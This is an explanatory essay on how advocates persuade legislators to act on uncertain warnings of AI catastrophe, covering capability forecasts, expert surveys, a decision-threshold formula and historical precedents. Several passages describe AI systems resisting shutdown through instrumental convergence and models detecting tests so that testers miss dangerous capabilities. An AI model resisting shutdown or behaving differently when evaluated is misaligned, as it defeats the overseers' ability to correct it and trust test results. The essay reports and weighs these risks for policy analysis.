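# Persuading politicians to act on uncertain warnings of catastrophe from AI

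## What legislators are being told, and what they are asked to do

Since 2023, scientists, campaign groups and people from inside AI companies have been warning legislators that AI may soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want laws to prevent it, some of them costly, passed before anyone can prove the prediction right. Some of this happens in public, in open letters and committee hearings, but much of it happens in briefings, which are private meetings where an advocate or expert explains the issue to a legislator or staffer. Staffers are employees who research issues, meet outside groups and draft text. A briefing usually ends with an "ask", the specific act the advocate wants, such as signing a statement or sponsoring a bill.

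The best-known public version of the warning is a single sentence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70 percent agreed with the sentence. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed a year later agreed. The sentence proposes no policy, so a politician can endorse it at little political risk.

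### From fast progress to loss of control

The warnings concern the AI trajectory, which is how AI capabilities are expected to develop over the coming years, and how fast. AI companies use AI models to write software and run experiments as they build the next models. In the usual account, models take over more of this work as they improve, until they do nearly all of it, which is called automated AI research. Better models then do better research, which produces better models, and progress could speed up until it yields superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

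The warners fear loss of control of such systems, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. A central argument for expecting this is called instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal, it will usually do better at that goal if it keeps running and has more resources. A system that plans well enough might therefore resist shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The argument applies only to systems that pursue goals of their own, and experts disagree about whether future AI will do that. It does not require the system to be malicious or conscious.

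AI companies are working openly on the research part of this account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

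In the one close look outsiders have had, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions. Capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. The commentary takes these conclusions as a sign that time is running out. The public cannot check them because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

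Faster research does not automatically lead to superintelligence, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two as separate claims. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately support the view that an explosion of progress would follow. For the feedback loop to work, more capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase overall research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments, and the effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of the objection that scarce computing power would block any gain, but that the shortage could still limit progress later.

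### The time horizon

People who claim that AI is advancing quickly usually cite a chart from METR. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the underlying test many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

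To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It gives AI models the same tasks, six attempts at each, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Write *t* for the human time a task takes and *h* for the model's horizon. The fitted chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

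where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. "Half the time" also hides a good deal of unevenness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the case of GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

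In March 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about an hour, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks, left that long-run figure alone but found faster growth since 2023, a doubling about every 131 days. Then came the November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the old seven-month pace, one hour would have grown to about seven in the same period. (Some press accounts go higher: Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a full work week, a figure he takes from the news site The Information.)

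The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons are least reliable for long tasks, because METR has mostly estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it. Comparing horizons by multiples is also misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

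Forecasters close to the data have guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

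The larger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The human timings come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's working day. The November results were much weaker on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of the tests useful, although the best recent model had reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

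Figures from real workplaces support this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and fail three quarters of one class of complex coding tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. He requires 80 percent success, a harder test than METR's usual 50 percent, and the extrapolations are not METR's own published results. Still, a legislator who hears "27 hours" would be wrong to picture an AI doing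 three days of an employee's work. Naam also believes that AI is improving more slowly at real work than the chart suggests. That dispute is more important, and the company data are too recent to settle it.

### Speed, danger and policy

Debates about AI risk often confuse three uncertainties: how fast capabilities will grow, whether powerful systems would be dangerous, and whether a given policy would help. Even a perfect measure of speed would address only the first. A legislator who accepts METR's whole chart may still expect companies to keep their systems under control. Legislators who are convinced of the danger may doubt the case for a pause, a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI systems, because developers abroad might carry on.

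How fast AI will advance, how dangerous it will be and which policies would help are separate questions that need different evidence. Test results are evidence of speed but tell us little about danger, where the case rests on experiments, incidents and arguments such as instrumental convergence. There is even less evidence on policy, and it is mostly comparison with other technologies. The answers also depend on one another. Rules on testing and reporting leave time to correct mistakes if AI advances slowly, but if automated research shortens the gap between generations of models, the rules may take effect only after the systems lawmakers had in mind are out of date.

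### How far the experts disagree

A legislator who turns to experts will find them divided on all of this. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), named for the large machine-learning conference, describes "immense disagreement" among them. Some expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. In the largest survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). So the fear is common in the field, but the survey does not show that most researchers expect disaster.

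*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an existential catastrophe from AI, and Field cites one researcher at 99 percent and another at effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and a tenth in AI safety. They rated their knowledge of technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

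Their opinions fell into two clusters. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Those in the second see AI as an agent that may develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Across the sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". Some people evidently hold both of these views, which are compatible.

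Field also found that 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and that the people least familiar with such ideas worried least. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and agreeing with the "overstated" statement was −0.23, and it could as easily arise because worried people read about the subject. The reading passages barely changed anyone's views. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the response rate was about 10 percent and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The two clusters are more useful to anyone preparing a briefing, since a listener who thinks of AI as a tool will not be persuaded by a chart showing faster progress.

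*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30 percent. They disagreed this widely on a question about capability alone, which didn't involve danger or policy. The extinction warning also competes with warnings about other AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 separate risks, any of which might have its own advocates lobbying legislators.

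### Who warns, who listens, and what counts as a response

The people who warn legislators about AI have different interests. Academics such as Hinton and Bengio have scientific standing. Campaign groups are persistent and make specific demands. The Future of Life Institute, for example, called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Current and former staff of AI companies can describe what they have seen there. The companies' chief executives warn of the danger while building the systems, so some listeners take them more seriously and others suspect a motive.

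An ordinary legislator can sign statements, speak in debates or sponsor bills, but rarely controls what becomes law. Staffers often decide which meetings happen and what the legislator reads afterwards. Committees can summon witnesses and publish findings. In Britain and Canada, ministers matter most because the government controls most of the legislative timetable.

"Did the warning work?" therefore needs a scale. The level of response is how far a politician or legislature has gone.

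| Level of response | A real example |
|---|---|
| Attention | In December 2023 US senators held a closed forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". |
| Public statement | In November 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises a potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. |
| Formal inquiry | A House of Commons committee investigated the governance of AI and in August 2023 listed the existential threat among twelve challenges. |
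| Binding safety rules | In September 2025 California enacted a law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. |
| Limits on development itself | In 2001 Britain made human reproductive cloning a crime. |

The last example comes from biology because, for advanced AI, this level has consisted mostly of demands and proposals. A country can skip a level, or pass binding rules that do little about loss of control. The scale measures how much politicians have committed to, not whether anyone is safer. Meetings and signatures, which are the easiest things for campaigns to count, belong to the two lowest levels.

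## When it is reasonable to act on an uncertain warning

The argument for acting on a warning before anyone has proved it right has five premises:

1. The harm could be very large.
2. Its probability is too high to ignore.
3. It may be irreversible.
4. The proposed measure would reduce the risk.
5. By the time proof arrives, it may be too late to act.

### Objections to the five premises

Critics object that human extinction is so large a loss that multiplying it by any probability above zero can justify almost any law. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that some people count every future human life in the loss, and that cost-benefit analysis with infinities tends to give absurd results. Advocates can answer by leaving such numbers out. A loss of $10 trillion, less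 than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, is enough to justify expensive precautions. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

The claim about probability is harder to defend. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about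 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question.

But nobody thought it unreasonable to point telescopes at YR4 while the estimated chance of impact was 2 percent. If it had stayed there, preparing to deflect the asteroid would have been reasonable too. Legislators who refuse to name a probability still have to judge whether it is low, because doing nothing is sensible only if it is. It is also easier to judge whether a probability is above some threshold than to estimate it precisely. Larsen (2023), writing for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, conceded to a US government advisory committee that past AI forecasts had been wrong in both directions. He concluded that it was unwise to be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away. That is a reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't give legislators a probability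 to weigh against the cost of acting.

Whether the harm would be irreversible depends on whether people would notice trouble in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they would, because companies give AI systems consequential tasks only after they do well at lesser ones. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws on the way, the company would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. But a system might do well because it has detected that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. However, the later *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.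 It also concluded that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control.

Even if the danger is real, limits on who may build powerful AI could fail because the know-how is widespread, or because developers in China and elsewhere carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such limits could also do harm by concentrating the market, so that many applications would depend on the same model and share its flaws. Advocates can reply that the most capable systems come from a handful of companies. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at the recent rate, and few organisations can spend that much. This makes a rule aimed at the leading developers more likely to work, but it will help much less once others catch up.

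Delay has advantages because evidence improves and an early law may fit later technology badly. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, while developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training. But Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. A legislature that waits for proof before it starts drafting will finish long after the proof arrives.

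### The decision threshold

A simple rule combines the premises. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe in a given year, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and *C* the yearly cost of the measure, including any benefits that people give up. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − *r*)*pL*, but society pays *C*. Acting is better if

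$$(1-r)\,pL + C < pL$$

which simplifies to

$$p \times L \times r > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

It is reasonable to act on an uncertain warning if the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the fraction of the risk that acting would remove, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure costs $50 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The measure is then worth taking if the annual probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the fraction of the risk removed, exceeds 0.5%. The less of the risk the measure removes, the more probable the catastrophe must be to justify it.

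| Fraction of the risk removed | Yearly probability above which the measure is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 100% |

If the measure removes 20 percent of the risk, a legislator needs to believe in a yearly probability of only 2.5 percent. If it removes 2 percent, the legislator needs to believe in a yearly probability of 25 percent. Few experts, even among the most worried, would put it that high. If the measure removes half a percent of the risk or less, no probability is high enough. Doubt about the remedy therefore matters as much as doubt about the danger, so an advocate also needs to show that the measure would work.

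Experts usually give their probabilities for a long period or for no stated period, and these look much larger than yearly ones. A constant 2.5 percent a year adds up to about 22 percent over ten years. Many surveyed AI researchers give a 10 percent chance of extinction. If that were spread evenly over twenty years, it would be about half a percent a year, well short of the threshold for a measure that removes a fifth of the risk. At that probability, the measure would be worthwhile if the loss were at least about $48 trillion, and anyone who takes extinction seriously will put the loss far higher.

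Multiplying averages can also mislead. A legislator might think that AI is equally likely to advance slowly or quickly. If it advanced slowly, the yearly risk would be 1 percent and a law would remove 38 percent of it. If it advanced quickly, the risk would be 9 percent and the law would remove only 2 percent of it, because the law would soon be out of date. Multiplying the average risk of 5 percent by the average reduction of 20 percent gives a benefit of $100 billion a year. The true expected benefit is $28 billion, less than the law costs, because the law works mainly when the risk is small. Anyone proposing a law against fast-moving AI should therefore explain how it would work if AI did move fast.

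The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. People who buy insurance do not treat the two as equal, and a society facing a loss it could not recover from has reason to act somewhat below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the opposite objection, that acting can do harm that has no price. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to require a stronger justification for a licensing regime than for a research grant. It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, since people can also reasonably object when a company exposes them to a risk they never accepted.

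### The value of waiting

Legislators can also wait and decide with better evidence. Suppose they think there is a one-in-four chance that AI carries a yearly risk of 10 percent, and a three-in-four chance that it carries none. The average is 2.5 percent, the level at which the $50 billion measure that removes a fifth of the risk breaks even. Suppose also that a year of research would show whether the risk is real. If the law would stay in force for ten years once passed, they should wait. Waiting costs nothing on average, because the measure would only have broken even that year, and it gives them a three-in-four chance of avoiding nine years of wasted spending, an expected saving of about $338 billion. If they could repeal the law as soon as the research came in, waiting would save nothing.

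Now let the risk in the bad case be 40 percent a year, so that the average is 10 percent. A year's delay then gives up $200 billion in prevented losses to save $50 billion in costs. If the law expires after three years, waiting avoids at most two wasted years, with an expected saving of $75 billion. The legislators should act at once. (Both examples ignore interest, and the fact that some catastrophes can happen only once.)

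Delay is worthwhile when good evidence is likely to arrive soon and could change the decision, and the law would be hard to undo. The case for delay is weak if the danger may come first, or if the evidence may never settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think research can reduce the uncertainty about AI. But they expect the two camps' differences to persist and consider a consensus among experts unlikely, so a legislator who agrees with them has little reason to wait for one.

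How soon the danger might come is partly a question about automated AI research. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that companies will automate it by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He spoke on 30 September 2026, 27 months before the end of 2028. If the chance is the same in every month, it must be about 2.5 percent a month, since

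$$1 - 0.5^{1/27} \approx 0.025$$

On that assumption, about 7 percent of the probability falls before the end of 2026 and about 32 percent before the end of 2027. A constant monthly chance is a simplification. If AI keeps improving, automation is less likely in the early months and more likely in the later ones.

Other informed guesses vary widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit less than 30 percent for full automation by the end of 2028, up from around 15 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives more than 60 percent, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Assuming the same start date and a constant monthly chance, these figures imply about 18 and 40 percent by the end of 2027.

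All of these figures are estimates of the chance that research will be automated. To use Kokotajlo's figure in the decision rule, a legislator also needs the chance that automated research would lead to a catastrophe, a number that is more disputed. If that chance is 5 percent and the catastrophe follows quickly, the combined risk is about 1.1 percent a year, below the 2.5 percent threshold. If it is 20 percent, the combined risk is about 4.6 percent a year, well above the threshold.

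The forecasts bear more directly on when to act. If a bill introduced at the end of 2026 takes two years to come into force, Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that automation will have happened by then. Waiting a year for better evidence before introducing the bill would delay protection until the end of 2029. One response is to prepare now for a decision later. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They call these "low-regret", and include among them joint work with China on ways to verify an agreement. Such preparation costs far less than a pause, and without it a government that later wanted a pause might be unable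 to arrange one.

### The evidence dilemma and the precautionary principle

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

Part of the delay is scientific, because developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, researchers often cannot explain why it produced a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. Better science would not remove the whole delay, because companies hold much of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. Anthropic, for example, recently made redactions in METR's study of its research.

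A law can shorten that part of the delay, so the dilemma is less stark than its name suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most restrictions, favour what they call evidence-seeking policies, along with transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By the decision rule, a reporting law that cost $500 million a year and removed only 1 percent of the risk would be worth having at a yearly probability of half a percent, and it would also better inform the next decision.

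The best-known principle for acting under uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In its modest form, which governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This form is compatible with the decision rule, since a measure still has to be worth its cost. Some campaigners defend a stronger form, which requires anyone who wants to do something new to show first that it is safe.

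The usual objection to the stronger form of the precautionary principle is that precautions carry risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that, if people applied the principle consistently, it would forbid both an activity and its regulation, because either might do serious harm. In *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019) give the example of someone who hears that some seafood contains mercury and may give up fish entirely, losing the benefit of its fatty acids. They conclude that a warning's value depends on how many people rightly heed it and how many heed it when they should not. Similarly, a pause on AI development might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay medical advances or deny defenders the tools to find flaws in their own software.

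The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to defend a strict version of the precautionary principle by limiting where it applies. He argues that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. The warnings about AI meet the first two conditions fairly well but not the third, since many people care a great deal about what advanced AI might bring. A legislator who wants to restrict AI still has to weigh the gains against the danger.

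### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case against restricting AI development. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions keeping control of it. They call AI a "normal technology", though *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Since nobody can say whether this view or the superintelligence view is right, they look for policies that help under both, or at least do no harm if their assumptions turn out wrong.

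Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups and consider three worth having however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and setting up direct defences such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes encouraging competition and the open release of models. They admit that the measures in this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course.

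They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning licences, bans on openly released models and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think governments could not enforce it as training gets cheaper, and that relying on it would leave society badly prepared when it failed. They prefer defences that block the later steps of an attack. Against a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails, these are spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. Against someone who wants a biological weapon, they are checks on who can buy dangerous materials.

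In May 2026 they defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, requires stronger justification for measures that restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal legislative process. They also cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government gave up, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and commerce. They estimate that restrictions can delay general access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

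A few months could be valuable if defenders used them well. Resilience also has a poor record, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and American governments have done little of it, partly because an order aimed at a few companies is much easier to issue. Legislators can pursue some resilience and some restrictions, but they have to compare the versions they are likely to get, and both will fall well short of the ideal.

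A deeper objection is that resilience may not protect against loss of control. Most of the examples of resilience involve people misusing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same defences would protect against an AI acting on its own, which is plausible if the AI is roughly as capable as the defenders but doubtful if it is far more capable. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, bases its reply on this point. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI cannot do.

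Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Much of the dispute between the two camps is therefore about whether automated research will produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Legislators who think it might can adopt the resilience measures that both camps support, but they still need a separate plan in case those measures are not enough.

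### The ozone treaty of 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from skin cancer by blocking ultraviolet light. Later research supported the chemistry, but the size of the danger stayed uncertain. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, and in 1984 it expected 2 to 4 percent.

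In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected unusual winds or solar activity.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying through the Antarctic ozone hole to find its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately not considered the hole and had relied on the wider theory that CFCs deplete ozone. The treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs and required richer countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. It also committed governments to review the limits regularly as the science developed. Within weeks, scientists announced aircraft measurements that strongly suggested chlorine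 was causing the hole.

The decision easily passes the threshold test. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The benefits extended well into the twenty-second century, so the total depends heavily on how one values the lives of people far in the future. But the treaty would have been worth its cost even if the estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right.

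Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, moving to a full phase-out, and substitutes turned out cheaper than industry had feared. Countries have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

The treaty is an encouraging precedent for acting before the science is complete, but a weaker one for AI. Few companies made CFCs, substitutes were in sight, and making less of the gas would clearly put less of it in the air. The rule's *r* was therefore high and easy to estimate, but it is neither for most proposals to control AI.

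### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests found a swine flu virus, which over 200 soldiers had caught. Experts believed it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. In March the director of the Center for Disease Control recommended vaccinating the whole population, and on 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the plan and asked Congress for $135 million.

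Nobody gave the president a probability of a pandemic, but Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, found that experts' private guesses had ranged from 2 to 20 percent. At the lowest guess, and assuming the vaccine would have prevented half the harm, the programme was worth its $135 million if a pandemic would have cost at least $13.5 billion. The milder pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans, by the estimates of the time. At $200,000 a life, a figure that American road safety officials used in the early 1970s, those deaths alone come to $14 billion. Given what people knew in March, paying for the vaccine was reasonable.

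The feared epidemic never came. By the end of the summer, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak of the virus, and nobody had found it spreading among people outside Fort Dix. Vaccination still began on 1 October. Officials suspended it on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

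In 1976 officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until there was a second outbreak. At least one of their advisers suggested this in March. The serious objection was that flu can spread across the country faster than health workers can vaccinate people. That objection weakened with every month that passed without a case, but officials kept to their plan. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised them for treating the decision to produce the vaccine and the decision to use it as one. The programme also had no point at which officials had to reconsider, whereas the Montreal negotiators provided for regular reviews.

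### Why outcomes are a poor guide

A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a warning gave the right probability. If an epidemic has a 10 percent chance of happening, a sound programme to prevent it will look like a waste nine times in ten, and officials who ignore the risk will look sensible just as often. Yet people remember the ozone treaty as a triumph and the swine flu programme as a fiasco mostly because of how things turned out. Successful prevention makes a warning even harder to judge, because the disaster that would have confirmed it never happens.

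Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, proposes judging such decisions by what officials could have known at the time. He asks whether they assessed the threat well and whether their response was proportionate and timely. A mistake counts as a failure only if people could have avoided it with the knowledge and means they had. By this standard, the American vaccine order of March 1976 was defensible, but the decision to start injections in October was much less so. Meyer's own example is the 2009 swine flu. The World Health Organization correctly predicted how widely the virus would spread, but was slow to recognise and announce that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted.

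Hindsight also distorts memories of the warnings themselves. Meyer notes that many of the celebrated early warnings of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda were in fact vague or hard to believe. Today's warnings about AI will look clearer than they are if a disaster happens, and sillier than they are if ten years pass without one, even if the risk was real. Legislators can protect themselves a little against this by recording, when they vote, what probability they assumed, how much they expected the law to help, and what evidence would make them repeal it.

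## How officials respond to uncertain evidence

Officials often do nothing about warnings they have good reason to act on. Researchers who study wars and genocides call this the warning-response gap. The popular explanation is that leaders have the information but lack the political will to act on it, because acting would be costly or unpopular.

The political scientist Christoph Meyer and his colleagues De Franco and Otto think this explanation blames leaders too quickly. In *Warning about War* (2019), they studied how three Western governments and three international organisations dealt with warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They argue in their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), that earlier researchers counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive those warnings were. Analysts had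 seldom labelled their reports clearly as warnings, and they had often hedged the alarming parts or buried them in routine news.

The disagreement affects what advocates should do. If politicians lack only the will to act, advocates should pressure them, but if the warnings were unpersuasive, a better warning might have worked on the same politicians.

### Four steps from warning to action

Meyer and colleagues treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion, and ask when it gets officials to pay attention, change their views and mobilise. They distinguish the knowledge claims (what is going to happen), relevance claims (why the listener should care) and action claims (what to do about it) that a warning can contain. Together these ideas give four steps: an official has to notice the warning, believe it, judge it more important than other business, and act. A warning can fail at any step, so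 judging warnings only by whether someone prevented the disaster is too crude.

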